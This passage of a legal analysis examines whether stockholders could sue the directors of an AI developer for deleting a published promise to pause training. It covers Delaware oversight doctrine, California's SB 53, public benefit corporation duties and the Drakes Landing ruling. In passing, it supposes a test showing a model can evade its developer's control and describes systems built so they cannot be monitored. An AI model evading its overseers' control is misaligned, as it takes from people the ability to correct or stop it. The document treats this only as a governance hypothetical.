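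Recent plaintiffs have failed by narrow margins. In a case about the advertising company The Trade Desk, the court found only one of four challenged directors lacked independence, according to Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court’s Dismissal in Trade Desk Derivative Suit*. Sidley's *Concessions and Particularity* (2026) describes a challenge to a drug company's sale of stock to insiders at a steep discount. Only two directors' impartiality was in dispute, and the plaintiff did not plead specific facts against either.

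### What would a stockholder gain?

Since any recovery goes to the company, each stockholder's gain would be small. If a suit over the deleted promise brought the developer $100 million, a little less than the AmerisourceBergen settlement, the gain before legal fees would be 10 cents for each $500 share.

| Stockholder | Share of a $100 million recovery | Loss if the company's value falls by 1 percent |
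|---|---|---|
| Strategic investor | $14 million | $700 million |
| Fund A | $1.5 million | $75 million |
| Fund B | $900,000 | $45 million |
| Former employee | $10,000 | $500,000 |

If the suit reduced the company's value by more than 0.02 percent, perhaps by delaying a funding round, every stockholder would be worse off even if it succeeded. A stockholder who did nothing would get the same 10 cents a share as the one who sued.

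Plaintiffs' lawyers often have a stronger financial reason to sue than their clients do. Facebook paid $68 million to lawyers whose suit ended with the company withdrawing a plan and paying no damages. A law firm might hope for a similar fee if a suit led a developer to restore its promise to pause. But the firm would need a client who owned stock on the day of the vote, and a private company has far fewer such stockholders than a listed one.

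### Venture funds

Venture funds usually protect themselves before any dispute begins. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that these funds typically insist on board seats and on preferred stock, which often carries a veto over major corporate actions. Through the board, they can hire and fire executives, approve budgets and influence whether the company is sold. A fund with these rights may learn of a safety policy change before the vote and object in private. Doing so is quicker than suing and doesn't alarm customers or future investors.

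On this view, large holders rarely sue because they have better tools, such as board seats and vetoes. But these tools are weaker at the leading AI developers than at an ordinary startup. Fan and Nguyen describe startup boards that answer to venture firms with most of the votes. By contrast, a foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's. In the running example, neither Fund A nor Fund B has a board seat or a veto over the safety framework.

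Large investors may not want to enforce safety limits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their traditional stockholders but left power with "superstakeholders", such as employees and suppliers with a large stake in future profits. Its main example is from November 2023, when pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's staff helped Sam Altman get his job back after the nonprofit's board fired him.

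The two views differ on whether a safety limit protects an investor's money. A well-informed fund should want to keep a promise to pause if it makes a ruinous accident less likely, and to drop it if it mainly lets competitors get ahead. But a fund can lose no more than its investment, while the public could lose far more in an accident. Even a fund that protects itself perfectly would therefore tend to accept more risk than the public would.

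Venture investors do sue when they think insiders have taken value from them. In *New Enterprise Associates v. Rich*, the investors objected to stock and options that they said insiders had received on conflicted terms. Fund A has much less reason to sue over a safety policy, because it could gain only $1.5 million and has a $7.5 billion holding to protect. Other founders may also stop taking money from a fund that sues a well-known founder. If Fund A strongly disapproves of the deletion, it can try to sell its shares, although that would end its right to sue.

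Even experienced plaintiffs can file a flawed complaint. In *Glean Tech Fund II LP*, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that nearly all of the claims were derivative, but the plaintiffs had neither asked the board to sue nor properly explained why asking would be futile.

### Strategic investors

The strategic investor in the running example has the largest share of any recovery, but its contract gives it the strongest reason not to sue. If it sells computing power, a pause in training could reduce its sales. If it distributes the developer's models, a pause could leave it selling an older product than its competitors. Either loss could easily exceed $14 million.

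An outside stockholder that has a designated director and does business with the developer every day probably knows more than any other outside stockholder. But that director could not sue on the company's behalf just by being a director. The Delaware Supreme Court so held in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), which involved a private company where one class of stock elected four of the five directors. The court reasoned that stockholders could already sue over any breach of duty. A director who lost a vote on the safety framework would therefore have to own stock or persuade a stockholder to sue.

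A strategic investor might object to a weaker policy, since a scandal at the developer could hurt its reputation, but it would be more likely to use its contract than to sue. For instance, it could refuse to distribute a model until the developer had tested it. In a lawsuit, a strategic investor is more likely to be a defendant than a plaintiff. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses $700 Million Derivative Suit* (2026) describes a minority stockholder's suit over Alcon's growing control of the biotechnology company Aurion. Alcon was an investor in Aurion and could designate directors and withhold consent to major decisions. The court dismissed all six counts.

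### Founders and employees

Founders who still run a developer are unlikely to sue over a policy they proposed or approved, and they may be among the defendants. A founder who has left is a more plausible plaintiff. In a 2016 case before the Delaware Court of Chancery, a co-founder and former chief operating officer of Simbol, who held about 1 percent of the common stock, sued the company's current and former directors, one of whom was a partner in a venture firm.

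Current employees often know more about safety than any investor, since they may have run the tests or read the objections to a new policy. But they would be suing the people who control their jobs, and much of their wealth may depend on the company's next funding round. Fan and Nguyen recount that in November 2023, nearly 670 of OpenAI's about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The employees rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast for safety. Their dispute was over one executive, so it doesn't show how they would react to a particular safety limit. But it suggests that employees with a serious objection would have more effect by threatening to leave together than by suing.

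The former employee in the running example is the most likely of the four stockholders to sue. This person has no job at the developer to lose and may know which warnings reached the board. The $10,000 gain would not justify the trouble, so the former employee would have to be motivated by a belief that the decision was wrong. A law firm would probably have to pay for the suit. Confidentiality agreements could make the former employee's knowledge hard to use, and a signed waiver could limit the right to inspect records.

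The former employee could reduce the financial risk by selling most of the shares first. Section 327 sets no minimum, so keeping even one share would preserve standing. The directors would probably argue, however, that a plaintiff with so few shares could not fairly represent the other stockholders.

### The foundation or trust

The OpenAI Foundation owns OpenAI stock, so it could meet the ownership rules. A trust like the one in the running example has no economic stake, and its standing would depend on how it gets its power to elect directors. If the power comes from a special class of stock, as at Anthropic, the trust is a stockholder and Section 327 does not require its shares to have financial value. If the power comes only from a contract, the trust probably cannot sue derivatively.

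Either body can replace the directors it elected, which is simpler than a lawsuit, and the new majority can restore the pause promise. The new board would also control the company's legal claims, so it could have the company sue the former directors without anyone having to prove demand futility. But the trustees would first have to conclude that the directors they chose had failed. If the trustees agreed with the deletion, or did not want a public fight with management, the board majority they elected would make it harder for any other stockholder to sue.

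## What must a stockholder prove when a board weakens a safety policy?

A stockholder who sues over a weaker safety policy must show that the directors acted in bad faith and that their conduct harmed the company. This is very hard to prove if the board heard the arguments and then openly voted for the change. A stockholder has a much better case if the directors knew that the law required the company to follow its published framework and let it depart from the framework anyway.

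### The forms of oversight claim

The Court of Chancery set out the modern oversight duty in 1996, when it approved a settlement with the directors of Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million to resolve charges over its payments to doctors. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). The directors in that case, who ran a bank, won because they had a reasonable system for reporting suspicious transactions, even though employees had failed to report some.

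*Stone* recognizes two kinds of bad faith, and lawyers name oversight claims after them. An information-systems claim alleges that the directors never set up a monitoring system, and a red-flags claim alleges that they had one but consciously ignored its warnings. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, restated both and stressed that directors are liable only if they know they are failing in their duty.

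Shapira adds the business-plan claim, which alleges that directors approved a plan to profit by breaking the law. Lawyers also call it a Massey claim, after a 2011 case about a coal company. Courts usually group it with oversight claims because it also depends on bad faith, although it accuses directors of choosing the wrongdoing rather than failing to oversee the company. An information-systems claim depends most on how important the risk was to the business, and a red-flags claim on how clear the warnings were. For a business-plan claim, judges ask how clear the law was and how widely the company broke it.

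### Ice cream, aircraft and a fast-food chain

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) revived the information-systems claim. In 2015, a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. The company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Because Blue Bell was privately held, the case also shows that the duty applies in full to private companies.

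Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety, as Willkie (2019) recounts. Management gave the directors general reports on operations and decided whether to mention food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough for a risk it called "mission critical", and let the suit go ahead. The stockholder did not have to show that the directors had received a particular warning and ignored it.

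Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. According to the corporate lawyer Patrick Meson, the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, received no regular safety reports and failed to act after the first crash. The Court of Chancery let the suit proceed in September 2021. The parties settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to create a safety committee with its own reporting requirements.

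Those reforms helped Boeing's directors defeat the next suit. In January 2024, a door plug panel blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Federal regulators then alleged ninety-seven instances of noncompliance. After inspecting Boeing's records, the stockholders devoted ninety-five pages of their complaint to reports to the board that they called red flags. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. By then the safety committee had a long record of work, including at least twenty-three meetings between January 2022 and July 2024.

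The judge found that many of the alleged red flags were ordinary business problems, such as an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic. Others were violations that the complaint did not show the board knew about, and some, such as debris left in aircraft, had no connection to the missing bolts. The hardest red flag for the directors to answer was "stamping", in which workers wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete. The board received a 2023 report that the problem had not meaningfully improved since 2021. But the report also described new training and an investigation of the causes, so the judge concluded that management was working on the risk and the directors did not need to step in.

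The two Boeing cases are unhelpful to anyone who wants to sue a well-organized AI developer. A board is exposed if it hears nothing about safety, but fairly safe if it regularly receives bad news along with management's plans for dealing with it. A developer with a safety framework, regular test reports and a committee that reads them looks much more like Boeing in 2024 than Boeing in 2018.

In January 2023, the Court of Chancery extended the oversight duty to officers in *McDonald's*, holding that they must monitor their own areas and report red flags upward. It refused to dismiss a claim that the company's former head of human resources had ignored sexual harassment. The court ultimately dismissed the case because the board had tried to fix the company's culture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). At an AI developer, the officer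 who runs the safety framework would owe this duty for safety testing.

### How often do oversight claims succeed?

In *Oversizing Caremark*, Shiman (2025) examined all the Delaware oversight decisions since 1996 and concluded that courts seldom impose liability, despite the doctrine's apparent demands. He calls the supposed revolution in directors' duties "more rhetoric than reality".

That conclusion is about liability, but a stockholder also cares about surviving a motion to dismiss, because defendants often settle after that. The first Boeing case and the Meta and AmerisourceBergen cases all settled after surviving one. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) describes another claim that survived, in September 2025, and in January 2026 the court let one proceed against a company's directors and chief executive over sexual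 misconduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026). The large settlements show what a surviving claim can be worth, but these examples don't show how often claims survive.

Trials are even rarer. Meta's stockholders accused Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders of ignoring warnings about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained Facebook users' data, and of having Meta pay a $5 billion fine to protect themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025) reported that the trial began in July 2025 and the parties settled a day later. The stockholders had claimed $7 billion and settled for $190 million. Because they settled, the judge never decided what evidence would prove the directors' bad faith.

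The Blue Bell case went to trial in February 2026, about nine years after Jack Marchand sued. Marchand died in 2022, and his estate continued the suit. A committee of Blue Bell's board investigated the claims, took them over, and then returned them to the estate. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), written a week after the trial ended and before any ruling, called a win for the directors highly probable. But it also reported that their testimony about Blue Bell's monitoring had drawn some skepticism from the court.

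### Why a recorded vote is hard to attack

In both information-systems and red-flags claims, the stockholder accuses directors of failing to act, but the board in the running example acted when it voted to delete the promise to pause training. A court would start by treating that vote as a business decision, which the business judgment rule would protect unless the stockholder showed that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or acting in bad faith.

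The stockholder would probably have to prove that the directors acted in bad faith. If the directors were merely uninformed, even through gross carelessness, the charter probably exculpates them and they would owe no damages. A claim based on conflicts of interest would probably not reach the trust's four directors. To show bad faith, the stockholder might point to warnings from the safety staff, but the Court of Chancery held in the McDonald's litigation that how to respond to a red flag is itself a business decision. If the staff objected to the deletion and the directors read the objection before voting, the directors would argue that the oversight system worked.

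The strength of the claim also depends on what else the board changed. A promise to pause governs what the company does after a bad test result. Deleting it leaves in place the tests and the duty to report them to the board, so the directors can still monitor the risk. If the same vote also ended the tests, or let management decide which results the directors see, an information-systems claim would become more plausible. The board would then have removed part of its own monitoring system, which is closer to Blue Bell than to a change of policy.

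The stockholders in the second Boeing case similarly challenged a decision, arguing that the directors had approved production targets that the company could not meet safely or lawfully. Zurn treated the targets as business decisions and found that Boeing had sometimes delayed them when defects or regulators required it. A court would probably treat an AI developer's release schedule the same way. If the developer had ever held back a model for more testing, its directors would cite that as evidence of good faith.

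### Business risk and breaking the law

Delaware courts are much more willing to find bad faith when directors ignore illegality than when they accept a risk. The clearest example is *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022). Hackers had inserted malicious code into an update from the software company SolarWinds and used it to reach thousands of customers, including federal agencies. Stockholders alleged that the board had failed to oversee cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed.

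The court reasoned that how much to spend on stopping outside criminals is a question of business risk, unless a law requires otherwise. It noted that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor such a risk, though it could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which bad faith might create that liability. In 2026, the court took a similar approach to B. Riley Financial's losses on a failed investment. Sidley's *Caremark Claims Limited* (2026) explains that directors must oversee their own company's compliance but need not detect wrongdoing at other firms.

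This matters for AI developers because outsiders would carry out many of the harms that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. A thief might steal a model, or a customer might use one to help build a weapon. Under *Bingle*, the board decides how much the developer does to prevent such harms, unless a law sets a minimum.

Courts treat risky business decisions differently from lawbreaking because they think they are bad at judging risks in hindsight. The outcome of a risk doesn't show whether taking it was sensible. Legal requirements are usually clearer, and directors have no discretion to knowingly violate them. In the Massey case, stockholders alleged that a board dominated by its chief executive had deliberately broken mine-safety laws to save money. The court held that directors who knowingly make a Delaware company seek profit by breaking the law are disloyal to it, even if they mean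 to enrich its stockholders.

The line is less clear than this suggests. Zurn quotes one decision that says a red flag may show that the company was breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", and another that says the ignored risks must be legal violations. Suppose a test shows that a model can evade its developer's control, and no law forbids further training. If the directors ignored the result, a stockholder might have a claim under the first wording but not under the second. Given *Bingle*, a stockholder would be unwise to rely on the first.

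### When a framework has the force of law

A stockholder would therefore want to show that the developer broke a law. That law could be Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the California law on publishing framework changes, in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The statute separately forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. Large developers now have a legal duty to keep promises that used to be voluntary, for as long as those promises stay in the framework.

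But SB 53 lets the developer change the framework if it publishes and justifies the change, and it must then comply with the new version. Assuming the developer in the running example is large enough for SB 53 to apply, its vote to delete the pause promise would break no law if the company published the change on time. The company would no longer have a legal duty to keep that promise, so the stockholder could not rely on one.

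The wording of a framework also affects what a stockholder must prove. If a company promises, "We will pause training if a model passes this test," a stockholder can show a violation by proving that a model passed and training continued. Anthropic's revised commitment to delay development depends on its leaders' beliefs, so a stockholder would need to prove what they believed. A board worried about liability therefore has a reason to prefer wording that depends on beliefs, which is an unfortunate side effect of a law meant to make safety promises binding.

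Amendments brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act close to California's law, and it too requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but it takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it would not help a stockholder challenge earlier conduct.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", whatever their own frameworks promise. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Deleting a safeguard could violate the Act if the remaining ones were too weak. But engineers and regulators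 can reasonably disagree about how much protection is enough, which makes it hard to prove that directors knew they were breaking the law.

Many developers have also signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to adopt and follow a safety framework. The code is voluntary, and breaking it does not automatically violate the AI Act, but a developer that ignored it would lose its simplest way to show compliance with the Act.

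Proving that the company broke one of these laws would not prove that its directors acted in bad faith. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* advises stockholders to treat a violation of SB 53 as one fact among several. According to the paper, a board whose lawyers never mentioned the statute and a board that heard about it and ignored it have both governed badly, but only the second has a bad-faith problem. The legal advice directors receive therefore matters more than usual, since a memo explaining SB 53 would help them comply and make it harder to claim ignorance if they did not.

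### Whose losses count?

The public would bear most of the harm in a serious AI accident, but a derivative suit recovers only what the company lost. If an accident caused $20 billion of damage and the developer had to pay $1 billion of it, the suit could seek only that $1 billion, plus the value of any customers or contracts the developer lost.

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, tried to get around this limit. He argued that most of Meta's investors own shares in many companies, so their wealth depends on the whole economy. He concluded that Meta's directors should avoid decisions that raise its profits while harming everyone else, such as keeping teenagers on Instagram at the expense of their mental health. His description of the investors was realistic, since institutions, many of them legally required to diversify, owned 75 percent of Meta's publicly traded shares.

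Laster (2024) dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in the company those directors serve. He wrote that American corporate law has rested on this assumption since the early nineteenth century. He compared McRitchie's complaint to the problem of a factory that profits by polluting, which the law can address through regulation or taxes. A company could also write a duty to diversified investors into its charter.

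The ruling leaves directors free to consider harm to outsiders, but ordinary fiduciary duties don't require them to, a position summarized in the title of CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024). A PBC's balancing requirement adds a duty to consider the people the company affects. In the running example, then, the stockholder would need to explain how the deletion hurt the developer itself. It might not have done so by the day after the vote, and the large contract two weeks later might even have raised the company's value.

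The stockholder could wait for a fine, a lawsuit or an accident, but would have to keep the stock in the meantime. The directors might then argue that the company still profited overall. For example, weaker safety rules might bring in $2 billion of profit and later cost $300 million in settlements. Shapira identifies how to calculate damages in such cases as an open question. If courts subtracted the profit, directors would owe nothing for the most lucrative violations, which would be hard to reconcile with the rule that profit does not excuse lawbreaking.

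### Does the doctrine fit AI developers?

The argument for applying the doctrine starts with Blue Bell, where food safety was mission critical for a company that sold ice cream. By the same reasoning, the safety of AI models should be mission critical for a company that sells little else. *The Ungovernable Machine* makes this argument for systems that improve their own code or training. A fault in such a system could spread to every product built on it, so a developer could not dismiss it as a local problem. The essay argues that when engineers disable logs or remove human approvals to save money, the resulting lack of oversight is deliberate. In its view, bad faith would be easiest to plead if directors heard that a design would make a system impossible to monitor and approved the design without further controls.

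The essay also concedes that no court had yet applied the mission-critical test to self-improving AI, and that Delaware judges have not automatically extended it to software. Blue Bell's case involved an immediate physical danger in a heavily regulated industry. SB 53 narrows the regulatory gap for the largest AI developers, but mainly by requiring them to comply with their own commitments.

The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* suggests that AI's potential for extreme harm could make it the "extreme hypothetical" that the judge imagined in *Bingle*. This reading omits that the directors in the hypothetical also acted in bad faith. A larger danger makes it less believable that directors forgot about it, but they can know about an enormous danger and still honestly decide to accept it. Meson writes that a decision to build or deploy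 AI is a "Caremark event" that exposes directors personally before anyone switches the system on. Directors may well have a duty to monitor the system from that moment. But they would be liable only if they neglected that duty in bad faith and harmed the company, and a tool that nobody has switched on has probably harmed no one.

Shiman's study and the second Boeing decision both support the view that lawyers and scholars are stretching the doctrine. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, read that decision as a warning against treating routine risk reports as evidence of disloyalty. They represented Boeing's directors, but the opinion supports them on this point. The sceptics are right about a board that knowingly accepts more risk within the law. They have a weaker case when the developer has no reporting system for dangerous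 test results, or when its directors knowingly let it break SB 53, and a stockholder could bring either claim under existing doctrine.

### Three versions of the running example

In the first scenario, the developer's directors make an informed choice to delete the promise, and the stockholder would almost certainly lose. The directors receive the latest test results and a memo from the safety team opposing the deletion. They question the chief executive, hear from an outside expert and discuss keeping the promise in a narrower form. They then vote to delete the promise, and the company publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The board's file would show that the directors understood the risk and chose to accept it, and SB 53 would allow the change. The safety team's memo would help the directors more than the stockholder, unless it warned that the company was about to break the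 law.

Suppose the safety team wrote the same memo, but the chief executive kept it from the other directors, who voted without knowing that a recent model came close to the threshold. Those directors would have a good defense, even though people outside the company might find this worse than an informed vote, because directors cannot consciously ignore a warning they never saw. In the second Boeing case, the judge set aside accounts of retaliation against whistleblowers because the stockholders had not shown that the board knew about them.

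The stockholder's best claim against the directors would depend on why the memo never reached them. If the company's rules let management decide which safety concerns went to the board, the case would resemble Blue Bell's. But if the rules required the chief executive to pass on the memo and he didn't, the board had a reporting system and he bypassed it. The stockholder might still have a claim against the directors if they saw signs of this. Matera, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog about companies that use AI to monitor compliance, argues that evidence of a failing monitoring system, such as a sudden drop in the number of alerts, can be a red flag. For this developer, the red flag might be that safety reports stopped arriving just before the vote.

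The chief executive would be an easier target, since officers owe an oversight duty too. A Delaware charter cannot exculpate officers in derivative suits, so the chief executive could owe damages even for gross negligence. But the claim would still belong to the company. Six of the seven directors were deceived and may be quite willing to sue. Because they face little risk of liability themselves, the stockholder would probably have to ask them to sue first and accept their answer.

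In the last version, the board leaves the promise to pause in the published framework, and a new model crosses the threshold. The company's lawyer tells the directors that SB 53 requires the company to follow the framework. They agree to continue training anyway and to keep the result secret, because the strategic investor is waiting for the model.

This is by far the strongest of the three claims. The directors knew about the promise, the test result and the law, and chose to break the law for profit, much as the stockholders alleged in Massey. Neither the business judgment rule nor exculpation protects a knowing violation. If at least four of the seven directors took part and are still in office when the stockholder sues, demand should be futile, even though the trust elected most of them.

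The directors would probably reply that they did not think the model had passed the threshold. This defense could succeed, because a director who honestly believes the company is acting lawfully is not acting in bad faith. The belief would not be absurd, since Anthropic gave unclear test results as a reason for revising its own framework. The directors would find it much harder to defend that belief against a clear test result and a frank email.

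The stockholder would also have to find out about the decision, most likely from an employee, and then show a loss. California's penalty of at most $1 million per violation is 0.0002 percent of the developer's $500 billion value. A substantial recovery would require a larger loss, such as revenue from customers who left when they learned that the company had broken its promise.

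## How does public benefit status change who can sue and for what?

Public benefit status also lets stockholders sue directors for failing to balance profit against the company's mission and the people it affects. But at a private company, only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can bring this claim, and directors with no conflict of interest will usually win if they informed themselves before deciding. In the running example, Fund A and Fund B would have to sue together. The former employee could not sue alone on this claim unless the company listed its shares.

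### What must directors balance?

Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and the company's stated public benefit. It does not rank these interests. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company, by contrast, may look after employees or customers only as a way of serving stockholders.

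A public benefit can be so broad that it supports either side of an argument. Anthropic's 2021 charter committed the company to developing advanced AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026), though Anthropic later revised the wording. A director could cite that purpose to justify keeping a promise to pause, because a dangerous model could hurt people, or deleting the promise, because a better model might help cure diseases.

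Members of the public cannot sue directors for balancing competing interests badly. Under Section 365(b), directors do not owe a person a duty merely because that person would enjoy the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by a model might sue the company under other laws, but directors owe the duty to balance only to the company and its stockholders.

Section 365(b) also gives directors a safe harbor. A director's balancing decision satisfies his or her fiduciary duties if it is informed, disinterested and not "such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes this as a business judgment rule written into the statute.

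If a decision falls outside the safe harbor, perhaps because the directors were careless, Section 365(c) still limits their liability. Unless there is a conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for exculpation, and it doesn't stop the company from covering the directors' legal costs. Owning the company's stock is not a conflict in itself, which matters at AI developers, where a director's shares may be very valuable. A company can use its charter to give up the protection for failures to balance, but few boards would have a reason to propose that.

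Section 365(c) also makes a derivative suit harder to start. Directors who cannot owe damages for poor balancing face no substantial likelihood of liability, so a stockholder with no other claim would probably have to ask the board to sue its own members. A direct suit for a court order restoring the promise would avoid this demand requirement, but the stockholder would have to show that the deletion harmed stockholders individually rather than the company. Delaware courts have not explained how a stockholder could show this for a failure to balance.

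### Who owns enough stock to sue?

Section 367 bars any suit to enforce the balancing requirement unless the plaintiffs, alone or together, own at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million worth of stock. Plaintiffs in a derivative suit must also meet the usual conditions, including owning stock at the time of the decision they are challenging.

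The developer in the running example has 1 billion shares, so the plaintiffs need 20 million of them, worth $10 billion. If the company listed its shares and they traded at $500, the plaintiffs would need only $2 million of stock, or 4,000 shares.

| Plaintiff | Shares | While the company is private (20 million needed) | After a listing at $500 (4,000 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic investor | 140 million | Qualifies | Qualifies |
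| Funds A and B together | 24 million | Qualify | Qualify |
| Fund A alone | 15 million | 5 million short | Qualifies |
| Fund B alone | 9 million | 11 million short | Qualifies |
| Former employee | 100,000 | 19.9 million short | Qualifies |

While the company is private, either fund could stop the suit by refusing to join, unless the other fund found others to sue with. The former employee could join the funds but could not replace either one.

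The two funds also have little margin for dilution. If the developer issued more than 200 million new shares before they sued, their combined stake would fall below 2 percent. A funding round as large, relative to the company, as OpenAI's in 2026 would leave them with about 2.06 percent. They should therefore file before the next round. The statute measures ownership on the filing date, so shares issued later should not end their suit.

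A listing would lower the threshold from 20 million shares to 4,000, and the former employee owns 100,000. Delaware courts generally allow about three years for fiduciary claims, so a stockholder whose stake is too small to sue today could wait for an IPO. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, the threshold was about 24,100 shares, which some early employees may well own. At OpenAI, which is still private, the 2 percent threshold is worth about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation. The known holders above that threshold include the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank, and all but the Foundation have commercial reasons to want faster growth.

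In a May 2025 letter about OpenAI's restructuring, the campaign Not For Private Gain (2025) called a PBC's duty to its mission "toothless in practice". The letter, whose signatories included a former OpenAI employee and a law professor, argued that only significant stockholders could enforce that duty and that no reported case showed any of them doing so. The first Delaware decision on PBC directors' duties came fourteen months later, in a case whose plaintiffs held far more than 2 percent of the company's stock.

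### Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park

MPower Financing is a private Delaware PBC that lends money to international students. Its debt terms required it to have at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it had tried and failed to sell new stock. Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of its debt and 25.5 percent of its common stock. They offered $20 million in new financing on the condition that they could convert the debt into stock.

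The final conversion price was $2.25 a share. Investors had paid $15.50 in the company's last funding round, in 2021. After conversion, the two firms would own nearly 85 percent of MPower, and the other stockholders' combined stake would fall from 74.5 percent to about 15 percent.

Tilden Park had designated two of MPower's nine directors, who recused themselves when the board first voted on the terms of the deal. The board then gave the decision to a special committee of three directors with no interest in the deal. A lawyer for the company recommended putting the deal to a stockholder vote, and the chief executive agreed, but one of Tilden Park's designees objected.

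The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and told the adviser to seek the same amount of money with much less dilution. Other bidders had nine days to submit terms. According to the complaint, the adviser did not approach several obvious candidates and turned away a group of existing stockholders who offered to raise $20 million. Stockholders with more than half of the company's stock then wrote to the board to object and ask for a vote. The committee approved the financing on March 28 without a stockholder vote.

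Eleven stockholders sued in August 2025, accusing the committee members of breaching their fiduciary duties and the two lenders of helping them. Together the plaintiffs owned nearly 30 percent of the common stock, almost fifteen times the threshold in Section 367. The court dismissed their case with prejudice on July 29, 2026, so they cannot file it again (*Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Cook, 2026).

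The plaintiffs had relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware case that requires directors selling control of an ordinary company to seek the best price for its stockholders. Courts applying *Revlon* examine whether the directors acted reasonably instead of deferring to them. Cook held that this duty does not bind a PBC's directors, because seeking only the best price is inconsistent with their duty to balance three interests. He did not need to decide whether a court should still look more closely than usual when a PBC's board sells control, because he found that the safe harbor in Section 365(b) protected the committee either way.

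Under the safe harbor, the plaintiffs had to plead facts showing that the committee's decision was uninformed, conflicted or so bad that no sensible person would approve it. They conceded that the committee members were disinterested. Cook equated the third ground with corporate waste, which occurs when a company gets essentially nothing for what it gave up. MPower had received money that it urgently needed, and the plaintiffs did not argue waste.

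The only remaining question was whether the committee had informed itself. The plaintiffs conceded that it had not been grossly negligent, but argued that it should have searched harder for a better deal. A better deal would serve only the stockholders' financial interests, and the complaint did not address whether the committee had considered MPower's students or its mission. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises PBC boards, points out that the plaintiffs used the words "public benefit" only once in the complaint, to describe what kind of company MPower was.

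The plaintiffs argued in a later brief that the committee had not balanced anything, since the record contained no sign that it had. Cook rejected this argument because it was not in the complaint and no specific facts supported it. When the plaintiffs said they lacked the records to plead more, Cook replied, "Plaintiffs could have sought books and records under Section 220 but opted not to." The committee's minutes might have shown that it discussed only money, or that it considered the students carefully.

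### How far does the ruling go?

Cook wrote that plaintiffs must plead that directors failed to inform themselves "as to the three interests". Morrison Foerster observes that, on this reasoning, directors might defend themselves by showing that they had considered any one of the three, though it advises boards to consider all of them. If that reading is right, it would be a serious problem for a stockholder of the AI developer. The MPower plaintiffs complained that directors gave too little attention to money, but a stockholder who objects to a weaker safety policy would more likely complain that directors considered nothing else. The directors could then win by proving that they had considered stockholders' financial interests, for example by closely studying the strategic investor's contract.

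This reading is probably too generous to directors. Section 365(a) requires them to balance all three interests, and a board cannot balance an interest it knows nothing about. The MPower complaint did not address two of the interests, so Cook did not have to decide what happens when plaintiffs plead specific facts about an interest the directors ignored. He was also ruling as a trial judge, and the Delaware Supreme Court could read the statute differently.

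The ruling protects outsiders as well as directors. When a charter exculpates directors, they owe no damages but may still have breached their duties, so a stockholder can sue someone who helped them. Under Section 365(b), the law treats directors as having satisfied their duties, so there is no breach that anyone else could have aided. Cook therefore dismissed the claim against the two lenders too. If the safe harbor protected the AI developer's board, a stockholder could not sue the strategic investor for helping the directors breach their duties by deleting the promise.

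Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that informed and disinterested boards of public benefit corporations (PBCs) should have significant protection and flexibility. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade publicly or plan to soon, so more cases should follow.

### Would the safe harbor protect the deleted promise?

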